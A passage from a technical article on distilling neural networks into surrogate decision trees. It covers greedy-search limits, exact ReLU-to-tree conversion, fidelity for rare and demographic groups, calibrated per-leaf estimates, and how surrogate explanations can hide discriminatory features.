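These figures depend on the distribution of inputs. Suppose instead that half of the applicants are risky and have each sign with probability 0.8, while the other half are safe and have each sign with probability 0.2. A tree that takes a majority vote of any three signs then agrees with the network on about 90% of applicants, because three signs are usually enough to tell which group an applicant belongs to. Correlations like this may partly explain why TREPAN's small trees did so well on real data.

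A penalty on new features is especially harmful when inputs are uniform. No single sign predicts the outcome well, so each test has a small gain. After the first test, the best second test has a scaled gain of only 0.046, so a penalty of k = 0.05 would stop every branch after one feature and leave the tree with a fidelity of 60.5%.

The function is still easy to put into words. "At least eight of these 15 signs" is a single m-of-n test of the kind TREPAN uses. Its explanation size is 15, but most readers would find it clearer than 12,870 rules with eight or more conditions each.

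### Features that matter only in combination

Greedy search can find the exact tree for the vote, given enough queries, because every unfinished branch has a feature with some gain. It can fail on much simpler functions. Suppose a network flags a card payment when exactly one of the card and the shop is foreign. This is the exclusive-or function, XOR, and a tree with three tests matches it exactly:

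```
Foreign card?
  yes: Foreign shop?
         yes: accept
         no:  flag
  no:  Foreign shop?
         yes: flag
         no:  accept
```

If half of the cards and half of the shops are foreign, independently of one another, the network flags half of all payments. It also flags half of the payments with foreign cards and half of those with domestic cards. The Gini index is 0.5 before a split on the card and 0.5 in both children, so the gain is zero. The gain is also zero for a split on the shop or on any feature that the network ignores. CART therefore can't use the gain to pick the card or the shop for the first split, even though testing one and then the other would remove all the impurity.

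In a finite sample, every feature has a slightly positive gain by chance, so CART in effect picks one at random. With 100 yes-or-no features, each test roughly halves the inputs in a node, so a million queries allow branches about 20 tests deep. Twenty random features include the card or the shop about 36% of the time. Raising this to 75% would require branches 50 tests deep, and so about 2⁵⁰ queries, or a million billion.

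*Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators* (Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian, 2024) formalizes this intuition in a theorem about which functions CART can learn efficiently. The theorem assumes d independent features, each −1 or 1 with equal probability, and a function that depends on only s of them. Any such function is a weighted sum of products of features. XOR, for instance, is the single product x₁x₂.

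The theorem depends on whether one can put the products in an order in which each adds at most one feature that has not appeared before. This is the "merged-staircase property", which has nothing to do with the staircase above:

| Function | Has the property? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ | yes | x₁x₂ adds only x₂ |
| x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | yes | x₁x₂x₃ adds only x₃ |
| x₁x₂ | no | x₁ and x₂ appear together |
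| x₁ + x₂x₃ | no | x₂ and x₃ appear together |

If the function has the property and its coefficients do not cancel one another, CART needs on the order of 2ˢ log d samples, and log d only doubles when the number of features d goes from a thousand to a million. Once CART has enough samples, its mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 2ˢ/n, where n is the number of samples. If the function lacks the property, the error stays above a fixed level until n grows exponentially with d, because CART cannot detect either feature in a pair like the card and the shop until the branch has split on the other.

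Tan and colleagues also show that the tree with the lowest training error, out of all possible trees, needs only on the order of 2ˢ log d samples whether or not the function has the property. So the failure comes from the greedy search, and an exhaustive search could avoid it but would take much more computation. The negative result holds even when the outputs contain no noise, so it applies to distillation. It also covers random forests and other methods that evaluate one feature at a time.

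Networks can learn some functions that greedy trees miss. Tan and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Margalit Glasgow that a network with one hidden layer can learn XOR from a number of samples roughly proportional to d. A greedy tree distilled from that network could fail to reproduce what the network learned. Whether a network can learn such functions depends on how it is trained. In one theoretical setting, with very wide networks, tiny training steps and a number of samples proportional to d, networks have the same limitation as greedy trees.

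With XOR, the first split has zero gain only if the features are balanced. If 70% of cards and 70% of shops were foreign, the network would flag 30% of payments with foreign cards and 70% of those with domestic ones. A split on the card would then have a scaled gain of 0.14, and CART would find the tree easily. Someone distilling a network can choose the queries, so they could draw the features unevenly to find such a pair. The resulting tree matches the network on all four combinations of card and shop, so its fidelity is 100% on any distribution.

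### When the penalty makes greedy search worse

In the XOR example with 100 features, an unpenalised tree gets many chances to pick the card or the shop by luck. With a million queries, it would agree with the network on about two thirds of new payments, compared with 50% for guessing. A tree with the new-feature penalty gets only one chance, at the root, assuming the penalty doesn't apply there. If it picks an irrelevant feature, no other feature has a gain above even a small k, so the branch ends. The penalised tree's fidelity, averaged over the possible choices at the root, is 51%.

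Numerical features cause a different problem. Once a branch has used an irrelevant numerical feature, it can split on that feature again without a penalty. These splits have a tiny gain by chance, so the tree can keep splitting on the feature until it reaches its depth limit.

The penalty can also defeat greedy search on functions that CART would otherwise learn. Take

f(x) = 0.1x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂x₃,

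with each feature again −1 or 1 with equal probability. This function has the merged-staircase property. CART splits on x₂ first, which removes about half of the variance. At the next node, x₃ has no gain and x₁ has a scaled gain of only 0.01. If CART takes x₁ anyway, x₃ then removes all the remaining variance, and the tree is exact. With k = 0.05, the branch ends after x₂, and R² is 0.50 instead of 1.

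Tan and colleagues call a weak first signal like 0.1x₁ a "soft" bottleneck. If its coefficient is α, CART needs at least on the order of 1/α² samples to get past it. Someone with access to the network can get these samples by running more queries. With the penalty, however, no number of queries is enough, because the gain of x₁ stays at 0.01, below the penalty k = 0.05.

Choosing k by its effect on fidelity gives some protection. In this example the unpenalised tree has no error, so Goldstein and Buja's rule would reject any k that ends the branch early. This works only if the unpenalised tree has enough queries and depth to find the exact solution. If both trees miss the pattern, comparing them won't show that they missed it. Deng and Runger's factor λ, used in place of k, would also let the tree continue.

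### Why an exact tree always exists

The staircase never matches its network exactly, however many steps it has. A tree whose tests can combine features needs only one test, "is x₁ + x₂ above 1?". If a network's units are piecewise linear, one can convert it into an equivalent tree with tests like this.

The most common such unit is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. It computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. For any input, each unit is either on, meaning it outputs z, or off, meaning it outputs 0. The activation pattern lists which units are on. For all inputs with the same pattern, the network only adds and multiplies by fixed weights, so it computes a single linear function. These inputs form a linear region.

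Schlüter, Nolte and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Rigorous Understanding of Neural Networks via Semantics-preserving Transformations*, illustrate such conversions with a continuous version of XOR, |x − y|, which becomes a yes-or-no function with a threshold of 0.5. A small network can compute it with two units in the first layer,

h₁ = ReLU(x − y) and h₂ = ReLU(y − x),

and a third unit that outputs ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 0.5). A positive output means "yes". To convert this network, take the units in order and make each one a test of whether it is on:

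1. The first unit is on if x − y > 0.
2. If it is on, y − x must be negative, so the second unit is off and needs no test. If the first unit is off, the second is on unless x = y, where its output is 0 either way.
3. The third unit's sum depends on the branch. If x > y, it is x − y − 0.5. Otherwise it is y − x − 0.5.

The result is this tree:

```
x − y > 0?
  yes: x − y > 0.5?
         yes: output x − y − 0.5
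         no:  output 0
  no:  y − x > 0.5?
         yes: output y − x − 0.5
         no:  output 0
```

The same procedure works for deeper networks. Once a branch has determined which units are on in the earlier layers, the sum in any later unit is a weighted sum of the original features with known weights. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that every feedforward ReLU network has a tree of this kind that gives the same output for every input. The paper mentions finding and storing all the regions as a challenge.

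### The cost of an exact tree

A network with N units has up to 2ᴺ activation patterns, which *Learning to Split* (2025) describes as too many to enumerate. *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (Lee and Jaakkola, 2019) shows that M units are enough to represent a tree that has 2ᴹ leaves and tests combinations of features, so 20 units can represent a tree with about a million leaves. The network can be so much smaller because different branches share the same weights, while a tree has to represent each branch separately.

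Many patterns are impossible, as in the example above, where the first two units are never on together. The number of possible patterns depends heavily on the number of features. A single layer of 50 units can divide a plane into at most 1,276 regions, but a six-dimensional space into about 18 million.

Schlüter and colleagues at TU Dortmund University have developed exact conversions that take advantage of this. They remove tests whose answers follow from earlier tests and merge identical parts of the tree, although the worst case remains exponential. Schlüter's doctoral thesis, *Towards Formal Explainability* (2025), develops the approach into a data structure for distilling networks exactly.

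In *The Power of Typed Affine Decision Structures*, a 2023 case study from the same group, Nolte, Schlüter and colleagues converted networks that recognise handwritten digits. Each network had five layers of 10 units. The 784 pixels in each image were too many for the conversion, so they used principal component analysis to reduce each image to a few numbers. They also converted the network's behaviour only in a small region around one image at a time. With two numbers per image, the structure for one region had 51 nodes. With six, the structure for a region around another image had about 4,600. The networks correctly classified about 46% of test images with two numbers and 74% with six, compared with 91% for a network that used all the pixels.

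The structure with 51 nodes describes every input in its region, so it shows exactly where the network stops recognising a particular 9. Nolte and colleagues used it to construct an image that looks almost identical to that 9 but that the network classifies as a 5. A surrogate tree fitted to a sample of queries could miss the region where this happens. But even the small structure is hard for a person to use as an explanation, because each test combines two weighted sums of 784 pixels.

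### Converting only the patterns in the data

Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, reduce the size of the tree in another way. Their algorithm, RENTT (Runtime Efficient Network to Tree Transformation), runs a dataset through the network, records the activation patterns that occur and builds only the branches for those patterns. On the data used to build them, the trees gave the same outputs as the networks up to rounding. They had these sizes:

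| Task | Features | Hidden units | Nodes in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute value | 1 | 8 + 4 | 39 |
| Linear function | 3 | 8 + 4 | 48 |
| Wine | 13 | 8 + 4 | 68 |
| Iris | 4 | 8 + 4 | 114 |
| California house prices | 8 | 8 + 4 | 159 |
| Diabetes diagnosis | 8 | 8 + 4 | 169 |
| Diabetes progression | 10 | 8 + 4 | 201 |
| Car evaluation | 6 | 8 + 4 | 398 |
| Forest cover | 54 | 64 + 32 | 7,638,684 |

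Twelve hidden units allow 4,096 patterns, so the trees for the small networks are much smaller than they could have been. The forest cover network has only eight times as many hidden units, but its tree has over 19,000 times as many nodes as the largest of the others. The dataset has 581,012 inputs, so the tree has about 13 nodes per input.

The first two rows show that an exact tree can also be far more complicated than the function the network has learned. The absolute value of x needs one test and two leaves, and a linear function needs a single leaf. The networks approximated both functions almost perfectly, but their exact trees have 39 and 48 nodes. An exact tree reproduces every division the network makes in the input space, including those that barely affect the output. A fitted tree can ignore these divisions, which makes it easier to see what the network does but harder to see how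 the network does it.

RENTT is much faster than an earlier exact algorithm from 2020. Monke and colleagues estimate from their measurements that RENTT's running time grows roughly as the number of hidden units to the power of 1.3 to 1.5, compared with a power of about 19 for the earlier algorithm. They also extrapolate that a network with 10,000 hidden units would need between 31 and 630 gigabytes of memory. Their implementation handles only fully connected networks, though their theory also covers convolutional and recurrent ones. Smooth units in the hidden layers, such as sigmoids, have to be approximated by straight pieces, and every extra piece makes the tree larger.

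With these savings, the tree is no longer guaranteed to match the network on new inputs. If an input produces an activation pattern that did not occur in the data, the tree has no branch for it, and adding one requires going back to the network for the weights. Keeping every possible pattern would restore the guarantee but, according to Monke and colleagues, would take much more time and memory.

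They call the resulting trees "too complex to understand" and summarise them as feature importances instead. A test normally gives some weight to every feature, so a single test can already have the largest possible explanation size. A penalty on new features would then have no effect after the root, because no new features would be left. The conversion also leaves no choice of splits, since the network's weights determine every test.

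### Exactness one correction at a time

Limiting a tree to single-feature tests does not prevent the growth in size, even when the original model also uses such tests. Audemard, Coste-Marquis and colleagues, in *A Rectification-Based Approach for Distilling Boosted Trees into Decision Trees*, cite a proof that converting a boosted tree, such as an XGBoost model, into a single equivalent tree can take exponential space. They therefore start with an ordinary tree and correct it only when it disagrees with the boosted tree on an incoming input.

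For each such input, they compute a rule that is guaranteed to hold for the boosted tree and change every branch of the decision tree that conflicts with that rule. In their example, a boosted tree grants credit to customers who earn more than $30,000 and have a permanent job. The decision tree gives a different result for three of the 12 possible kinds of customer. For instance, it grants credit to a customer who earns between $20,000 and $30,000, has repaid an earlier loan and has a permanent job, while the boosted tree does not.

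The boosted tree refuses everyone who earns $30,000 or less, so the method uses this as the rule. Applying it also corrects the decision for similar customers who have not repaid a loan. The only remaining disagreement is over customers who earn more than $30,000 and have repaid a loan but have no permanent job. The method does not correct this disagreement until one of them applies. Every correction reduces the number of disagreements, but the tree may grow each time. To use the method on a network, one would need a way to compute rules guaranteed to hold for the network.

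## Does the agreement hold on the inputs that matter?

A surrogate tree can be wrong about every member of a small group and lose only a point or two of fidelity. Whether a penalised tree captures such a group depends on k, the minimum leaf size and the inputs used as queries.

### A rare flag

Suppose a network approves a loan whenever a score x₁ is positive, and also whenever the applicant has a rare flag, for example because they work for the bank. Half of all applicants have a positive score, 2% have the flag, and the two are independent. A tree that tests only x₁ is wrong about applicants who have the flag and a low score:

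| Inputs | Share of all applicants | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 100% | 99% |
| Applicants with the flag | 2% | 50% |
| Applicants with the flag and a low score | 1% | 0% |

Someone reading this tree would not learn that the flag exists, and a lender who wanted to hide the flag could publish the tree and truthfully report its fidelity as 99%.

CART would find the flag if given enough queries. It splits on x₁ first, with a scaled gain of 0.96 against 0.02 for the flag. Among applicants with low scores, the network then rejects 98% and approves 2%, and a split on the flag separates them perfectly. The scaling that Goldstein and Buja use gives this split a gain of 1, so it survives the new-feature penalty for any k below 1. (Dividing by the impurity of the root instead would give only 0.08.)

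The tree keeps the flag despite the penalty only because the flag always leads to approval. Suppose instead that the network approves a share q of the low-scoring applicants with the flag, depending on other features. For a rare flag, the scaled gain is then close to q. It is 0.49 if the network approves half of them and 0.10 if it approves a tenth. With a penalty of k = 0.27, the value in one of the Boston Housing trees, the tree would keep the flag in the first case and drop it in the second.

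Low-scoring applicants with the flag make up only 1% of the data, so Goldstein and Buja's minimum leaf size of 5% blocks the split for any value of k. A surrogate tree can use a much lower minimum, since one can generate more queries for a small leaf.

TREPAN, as Craven and Shavlik configured it, would miss the flag even without a penalty on new features. It stops splitting a node once there is high confidence that at least 95% of the node's inputs belong to one class, and the network rejects 98% of the inputs in this node. SER-DT would find the flag. Souza and colleagues multiply the children's impurity by 0.97 when a test uses a feature the tree has already used, but splitting on the flag separates the classes perfectly, so the impurity is 0 and no other split can score lower. They also state no minimum leaf size that might block the split.

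Even if the algorithm can find the flag, the rule for choosing k may select a tree that omits it. Suppose the rest of the network is more complicated, so that an unpenalised tree captures the flag but disagrees with the network on 10% of other inputs. With c = 0.10, the penalised tree may disagree on 11%, and the extra 1% could be all the low-scoring applicants with the flag. Overall fidelity would then fall from 90% to 89%, while fidelity for those applicants would fall from 100% to 0%.

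### Which inputs to query

Fidelity also depends on how often the flag appears among the queries. Here are the scores of two trees with a single test each:

| Queries | Share with the flag | Tree that tests only x₁ | Tree that tests only the flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real applicants | 2% | 99% | 51% |
| Flag given to half of the queries | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| Only applicants with the flag | 100% | 50% | 100% |

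Training data has roughly the right mix of applicants but may contain very few rare cases. Out of 300 training inputs, only three on average would have the flag and a low score, and there is a 5% chance that none would.

Drawing each feature independently, as TREPAN does, can make a rare group even rarer among the queries. Suppose the network approves low-scoring applicants only if they have two flags, and 2% of real applicants have both flags while the rest have neither. Drawing the flags independently would give both to only 0.04% of the queries. Giving each flag to half of the queries would make the group easy to find, but about half of the queries would then have only one flag, and no real applicant has just one.

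In *Explaining neural networks without access to training data*, Marton, Lüdtke and colleagues (2024) trained a network to predict defaults from data on 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan. They then fitted a CART tree to the network's outputs on randomly generated clients, as someone without the training data might have to. The tree agreed with the network on 82.7% of the generated clients but only 25.3% of the real ones, so someone who could test it only on generated clients would have thought it fairly good. Its first test was whether a past monthly payment exceeded 373,000, which was true of only six real clients. Of the others, 29,928 reached a single leaf that predicted default.

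This tree was unlucky. Trees made with the same sampling method averaged 69.2% on real clients over ten trials. More queries alone would not have fixed the problem, because Marton and colleagues found that using more than 10,000 did not raise fidelity.

Their alternative is the I-Net, a second network that takes the weights of the first as input and outputs a tree. They train it on many networks, each fitted to a synthetic dataset, to output trees that match each network on that network's training data. The I-Net can then explain a new network from its weights, without querying it. Across eight real datasets, its trees had an average fidelity of 86.2%, compared with 73.2% for the best of three ways of sampling queries.

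On the credit card network, the I-Net's tree reached a fidelity of 75.8%, only about one percentage point higher than a tree that always predicted "no default" would reach. The sampled tree predicted default for all but seven clients and matched the network 25.3% of the time, so the network predicted default for about a quarter of clients. Always predicting "no default" would therefore match the network about 74.7% of the time.

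Marton and colleagues argue that it matters more for a surrogate to match the network where there are many inputs than where there are few. This makes sense when the sparse regions contain no real clients. But people in rare groups also fall in sparse regions, and they may want to know why the network turned them down.

### Fidelity by group

Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured how much fidelity varies between groups. They trained networks on four datasets, fitted small decision trees to the outputs and compared the fidelity for people of different sex or race. The figures are in percentage points:

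| Task | Groups | Average fidelity minus that of the lowest group | Average difference between two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | sex (2) | 1.1 | 3.4 |
| Passing the bar exam | race (5) | 11.5 | 7.4 |
| Death in intensive care | sex (2) | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| Reoffending | race (2) | 0.9 | 2.3 |

The gaps were small on three datasets and large on the fourth, where the data has more groups and most students pass.

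The group with the lowest fidelity is not always the smallest. With two groups, the lower one falls short of the average by the difference between them times the other group's share of the data. For income, the shortfall is 1.1 and the difference is 3.4, so the other group's share is about a third, and the group that the tree imitated less well probably made up about two thirds of the people. One therefore has to measure fidelity in every group, not just the minorities.

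Balagopalan and colleagues report that trees with fewer features sometimes had larger gaps, though the gap did not change steadily with the number of features. They varied the number of features available to the whole tree, but the new-feature penalty limits the number on each branch, so their result is only indirect evidence about penalised trees.

A tree can have equal fidelity in two groups and still be misleading about whether the network treats them equally. Suppose the network approves 50% of applicants in each group, and the tree has 95% fidelity in both. If all the tree's errors are wrong approvals in one group and wrong rejections in the other, it approves 55% and 45%, a gap of ten points that the network does not have. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that, in general, the tree's gap in approval rates differs from the network's by exactly the difference in average error between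 the groups, counting wrong approvals as positive and wrong rejections as negative. The direction of the errors is therefore worth reporting along with each group's fidelity.

### A fidelity estimate for every leaf

Reporting agreement by group works only for groups someone thought to name. Johansson, Löfström and Ståhl (2022), in *Well-Calibrated Rule Extractors*, instead give each leaf its own fidelity estimate.

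A tree already provides a crude estimate. If the network gives the same output for 95 of the 100 training inputs in a leaf, one might expect a fidelity of 95% there. This is usually too optimistic, because CART chose its splits to make the outputs of those particular inputs agree. Johansson and colleagues therefore hold back a third of the data and correct the estimates with a technique called Venn-Abers prediction. For a network that answers yes or no, it works like this:

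1. Give each leaf a score, the share of its training inputs for which the network outputs "yes".
2. Run the held-back inputs through the tree and the network, and record each input's leaf score and network output.
3. Add the new input to this list as if the network had answered "no". Fit a function that estimates the probability of "yes" from the score and never falls as the score rises. Its value for the new input is the lower end of an interval.
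4. Repeat step 3 as if the network had answered "yes", which gives the upper end.

In the simplest case, the estimate for a leaf depends only on the held-back inputs that reach it. If the network outputs "yes" for 18 of 19 such inputs, the interval runs from 18/20 to 19/20, or 0.90 to 0.95. With 189 out of 199, it runs from 0.945 to 0.95. A wide interval therefore means that few inputs support the estimate.

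Johansson and colleagues first demonstrate the method on a network with five hidden layers that predicts whether a molecule inhibits an enzyme involved in breaking down drugs. One leaf predicts no inhibition for molecules with a low LogP (a measure of how they dissolve), with an interval of 0.961 to 1.0. Another predicts inhibition from five features, with an interval of 0.929 to 0.995. A third uses only two features, has an interval of 0.451 to 0.656, and is labeled "Indecisive" instead of giving a prediction. A chemist could rely on the first two rules as descriptions of the network and would know not to rely on the third.

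They then extracted trees from networks on 25 two-class datasets, without a penalty on new features. These are the averages:

| | Without calibration | With calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity on new inputs | 88.3% | 88.2% |
| Estimated minus actual fidelity | +6.0 points | −0.7 points |
| Calibration error | 6.4 points | 1.8 points |

Johansson and colleagues calculate the calibration error by sorting the estimates into five ranges and averaging the absolute differences between estimated and actual fidelity in each range, weighted by the number of inputs. Calibration reduced the error on 22 of the 25 datasets. They say that the error rose on only two, but their table shows three increases. Calibration mattered most on a dataset of sonar readings, where the uncalibrated tree had an estimated fidelity of about 91% and an actual fidelity of 71.5%.

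Calibration leaves fidelity almost unchanged, but it gives readers a much better idea of how far to trust the tree. A calibrated estimate is an average over inputs that the tree groups together, so it can't reveal differences between them. In the flag example, the leaf for low scores would correctly get an estimate of about 98%, although the tree is wrong about everyone in it who has the flag. Johansson and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that a user would know exactly how well the tree approximates the network for every input.

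The estimates can also hide differences between leaves, because leaves with the same score get the same interval. If a tree grows until every leaf is pure, all its scores are 0 or 1, so there are only two intervals. These may be right on average without showing which leaves are wrong. Someone who can query the network could avoid this by generating new inputs inside each leaf and counting the disagreements there.

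### An audit with planted flaws

In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) planted known faults in models. Their study can be used to check whether auditors with the most faithful surrogates miss the fewest faults, as they should if high fidelity is enough to expose them.

They trained eight models on data from a large stroke trial to predict death, or death or dependency, within six months. They then made three flawed copies of each model. The first underestimated the risk for a subgroup of patients, the second reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and the third had an abrupt step in risk at an arbitrary value of a variable such as age. GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, audited all 32 models three times each. It could query a model but not see inside it, and its instructions did not mention planted flaws. It had to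 return a surrogate and a list of problems.

The surrogates were formulas that added up simple terms, not trees, and they had a median of 128 terms. Liu and Yang measured their fidelity on the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the predicted risk:

| Audited model | Mean R² | Mean absolute difference | Runs that found the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.995 | 0.010 | 15 of 18 |
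| Explainable boosting machine | 0.990 | 0.085 | 18 of 18 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.977 | 0.141 | 18 of 18 |
| Neural network | 0.941 | 0.269 | 18 of 18 |

The audits found every flaw in the neural networks, whose surrogates had the lowest fidelity. The only flaw they missed was in a logistic regression, the kind of model whose surrogates had the highest fidelity. An audit can therefore miss a flaw even when the surrogate's average fit is nearly perfect. But this was one model out of 24, and its flaw was the smallest of the planted reversals, so the result doesn't show that fidelity is unrelated to finding flaws.

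A surrogate's fit would also be a poor warning that it had missed a flaw. In one neural network, Liu and Yang lowered the log-odds by 1 for women who had lost half of their visual field, about 8% of patients. A surrogate that matched this network perfectly except for the flaw would have a mean absolute difference of about 0.08. It would appear to fit better than the actual surrogates of the neural networks, whose average difference was more than three times as large.

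The language model listed the problems separately after running its own tests on the models, so the audit does not show that a person could have found the flaws by reading the surrogates. Liu and Yang also wrote a script to look for the three kinds of flaw, again using only queries, and it found all 24. Both the script and the language model detected a flaw that reversed the effect of being unconscious, though it affected only 1% of patients. This flaw was very large, changing the log-odds by an average of 3.85, enough to turn a predicted risk of 90% into 16%.

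The language model's reports of problems also needed checking. Liu and Yang did not find 15% of the checkable problems in the audited models, though some of these may hold for the particular kind of patient the language model tested. Of the 24 audits of unflawed models, 21 listed at least one problem. The instructions described the three kinds of problem to report, so nobody knows how well the method would find other kinds.

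### Weights and targeted queries

If one knows in advance which inputs matter, one can give them more weight when growing the tree. If each applicant with the flag counts ten times, low-scoring applicants with the flag make up 8.5% of the total weight, which is enough for their own leaf if the 5% minimum applies to weight instead of the number of inputs. Even when divided by the impurity of the root, the gain from splitting on the flag rises from 0.08 to 0.58. The weighted fidelity of the tree that tests only x₁ is 91.5%, compared with 99% unweighted, so a rule for choosing k would also be less likely to accept that tree.

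How much the weights help depends on how the algorithm uses them. In SER-DT, for instance, the weights affect only which tests the algorithm allows, and the formula that chooses among those tests counts every input equally.

Balagopalan and colleagues tried a related remedy, repeating inputs from smaller groups until every group was equally common. For trees, this did not reliably narrow the gaps in fidelity, and in one case it made the gap much wider, possibly because copies of the same few people add no information about others in their group. Running the network on new inputs from the group would provide that information.

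One can also limit the loss separately for each group when choosing k. A version of Goldstein and Buja's rule would accept a penalised tree only if disagreement rose by at most 10% within every named group. In the earlier example, the unpenalised tree makes no errors on low-scoring applicants with the flag, so this rule would reject any tree that gets even one of them wrong.

Targeted queries can find groups of inputs that nobody has identified in advance. *Data Synthesis for Testing Black-Box Machine Learning Models* (2021) describes a method that extracts a tree with TREPAN and generates test inputs to cover as many of its branches as possible. The generated inputs revealed robustness failures on about 45% more branches than the same number of ordinary test inputs. But the method varies inputs only across the surrogate's branches, and a tree that tests only x₁ has no branch for the flag.

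A simpler search changes one feature at a time. For example, it adds the flag to ten applicants who don't have it and runs the network on them again. The output changes for everyone with a low score, so the chance that none of the ten outputs changes is about one in 1,000. Testing 20 yes-or-no features this way takes only 200 extra queries. The search would probably miss a rule that requires two rare flags together, because adding either one alone would change nothing for most applicants.

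Another check is to label each query by whether the tree and the network agree, then fit a second tree to those labels to find where the two disagree. In the flag example, the second tree would split on the flag first, with a scaled gain of 0.49 compared with 0.01 for x₁. This works only if the queries include enough applicants with the flag.

### Declining to explain

One can use a tree only where it is faithful to the network, rather than trying to make it faithful everywhere. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) shows that covering fewer inputs allows a better trade-off between fidelity and complexity. *Context-Adaptive Inference* recommends reporting coverage (the share of test cases where a local surrogate fits acceptably) and marking regions where a global surrogate is unreliable.

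Several methods select which inputs to leave out. *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (2026) develops trees that make their own predictions on simple inputs and pass complicated ones to a black-box model. Only the tree determines which inputs to pass on, so a tree that doesn't test the flag could not single out the applicants who have it. In *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025), a separate model scores the quality of each explanation, and if the score is too low, the user gets neither the explanation nor the prediction. Training that model requires explanations whose quality is already known.

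A single decision is easier to check because the network's output is already known. One can run the tree on the same input and withhold its explanation if the two disagree. In the flag example, 99% of applicants would still get an explanation, but everyone left without one would have the flag. Coverage among applicants with the flag would be only 50%, so coverage, like fidelity, should be reported by group.

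## Does the tree name the features that the network depends on?

A surrogate tree can match a network's output on almost every input and still split on a feature that the network ignores. When two features are correlated, either can predict the network's output, and the new-feature penalty favours the one already used in the branch. The features in a tree also depend on who chose the queries and, to some extent, on chance. To find out which features the network responds to, one has to change their values and rerun the network.

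### A familiar feature in place of the right one

Suppose a branch has already tested debt. Of the applicants who reach the next node, the network rejects the half with more than four credit cards and approves the rest. People with many cards usually have large debts, so the test "debt above 50% of income" agrees with the network on 95% of these applicants, and its errors are split evenly between the two groups.

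A split on the number of cards removes all the impurity, so its scaled gain is 1. A split on debt leaves two children with a Gini index of 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095, down from 0.5, so its scaled gain is 0.81. CART therefore splits on the number of cards. With a new-feature penalty above 0.19, it splits on debt again. If the branch ends there, fidelity at this node is 95%, but it is 0% for the applicants on whom the two tests disagree.

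More generally, if a familiar feature disagrees with the network on a share e of the inputs in such a node, its scaled gain is (1 − 2e)², and it replaces the right feature when

k > 4e(1 − e).

With k = 0.27, the value in one of the Boston Housing trees, a familiar feature could win even if it were wrong on 7% of the inputs. SER-DT would still choose the cards, for the same reason it would find the rare flag in the previous section.

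Goldstein and Buja's rule for choosing k may allow the tree to test debt instead of cards, just as it may allow a tree to drop a rare group. If a tenth of all queries reach this node, the substitution raises the tree's total disagreement by only half a percentage point.

Splits further down the tree can still correct the error. In each child, a split on the number of cards separates the outputs perfectly and has a scaled gain of 1, so any k below 1 still allows it. The tree then uses both features and matches the network at this node. But a depth limit could rule out this split, and a minimum leaf size of 5% would, since the misclassified applicants in each child are only 0.25% of all queries.

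The penalty's main benefit is shorter branches, which it achieves by substituting a feature already in use for a new one. This substitution preserves most of the tree's fidelity only if the familiar feature predicts the output almost as well as the new one. The finished tree doesn't show whether the familiar feature predicts well because the network uses it again at another threshold or only because it is correlated with the feature that the network uses.

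A reader who only wants to predict what the network will do with similar applicants can accept the substitute. It is a poor guide for someone who wants to act on the explanation, because an applicant who pays off the debt but keeps all the cards will be turned down again. The substitute is also risky if the network will be used on a different population, where people with many cards may have small debts, or if an auditor wants to know whether the network uses a forbidden feature. The auditor could set k to zero for such features, so that the tree at least doesn't avoid them.

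### What readers infer from the features

People's trust in a model can depend heavily on which features its explanation names. Lakkaraju and Bastani asked 47 law students which of 37 features a model should use to predict whether a defendant released on bail would flee or reoffend. The students objected most to race and gender, and most wanted the model to use earlier jail terms and failures to appear in court.

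Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that did the opposite, along with three explanations of it. All four were sets of if-then rules, not networks or trees. They showed each of 41 participants either the model or one explanation, and asked whether the participant would trust the model enough to deploy it:

| What participants saw | Fidelity | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Would trust the model |
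|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | yes | no | 9.1% |
| Explanation 1 | 97.3% | no | no | 70% |
| Explanation 2 | 98.9% | yes | yes | 10% |
| Explanation 3 | 98.2% | no | yes | 88% |

Only about ten people saw each version, but the differences were very large. The instructions had warned participants that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. Fidelity varied by less than two percentage points, so it didn't help identify the misleading explanations.

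Lakkaraju and Bastani also prove a bound on how much fidelity such an explanation has to lose. Suppose the best explanation of any kind disagrees with the original model on 2% of inputs, and some complicated model without the forbidden features disagrees with the original on only 1%. If leaving out those features makes the complicated model no harder to explain, then some explanation without them disagrees with the original model on at most 2% + 2 × 1% = 4% of inputs.

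They left race and gender out on purpose. A new-feature penalty could keep such features out of the tree without anyone intending it, because it favours numerical features over yes-or-no ones, and datasets often record gender as a yes-or-no feature.

### Pushing a test out of sight

A tree can also contain the right feature but show it so far down that a reader overlooks it. In *Hacking a surrogate model approach to XAI*, Wilhelm and Zweig (2024) imagine a bank that must explain its lending model with a decision tree. The regulator limits the tree's depth to keep it readable. The bank lends only to elves who earn more than 10 coins a month, and never to ogres.

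In their example, the bank fits the tree to ten customers. Three of the six elves and two of the four ogres earn more than 10 coins, so the model approves three customers and rejects seven, which gives a Gini index of 0.42. CART compares two splits:

| First test | Groups (approved, rejected) | Average Gini index after the split |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | above 10 coins (3, 2); others (0, 5) | 0.24 |
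| Species | elves (3, 3); ogres (0, 4) | 0.30 |

CART therefore splits on salary first, and on species only among those who earn enough. A tree that split on species first would make the same decisions, but Wilhelm and Zweig expect readers to find it more discriminatory.

They prove a general rule for models that approve a customer only if every feature has a favourable value. Let pᵢ be the share of customers with a favourable value of feature i, and let P be the product of all these shares. If the features are independent, a split on feature i leaves an average Gini index of

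2P(1 − P/pᵢ).

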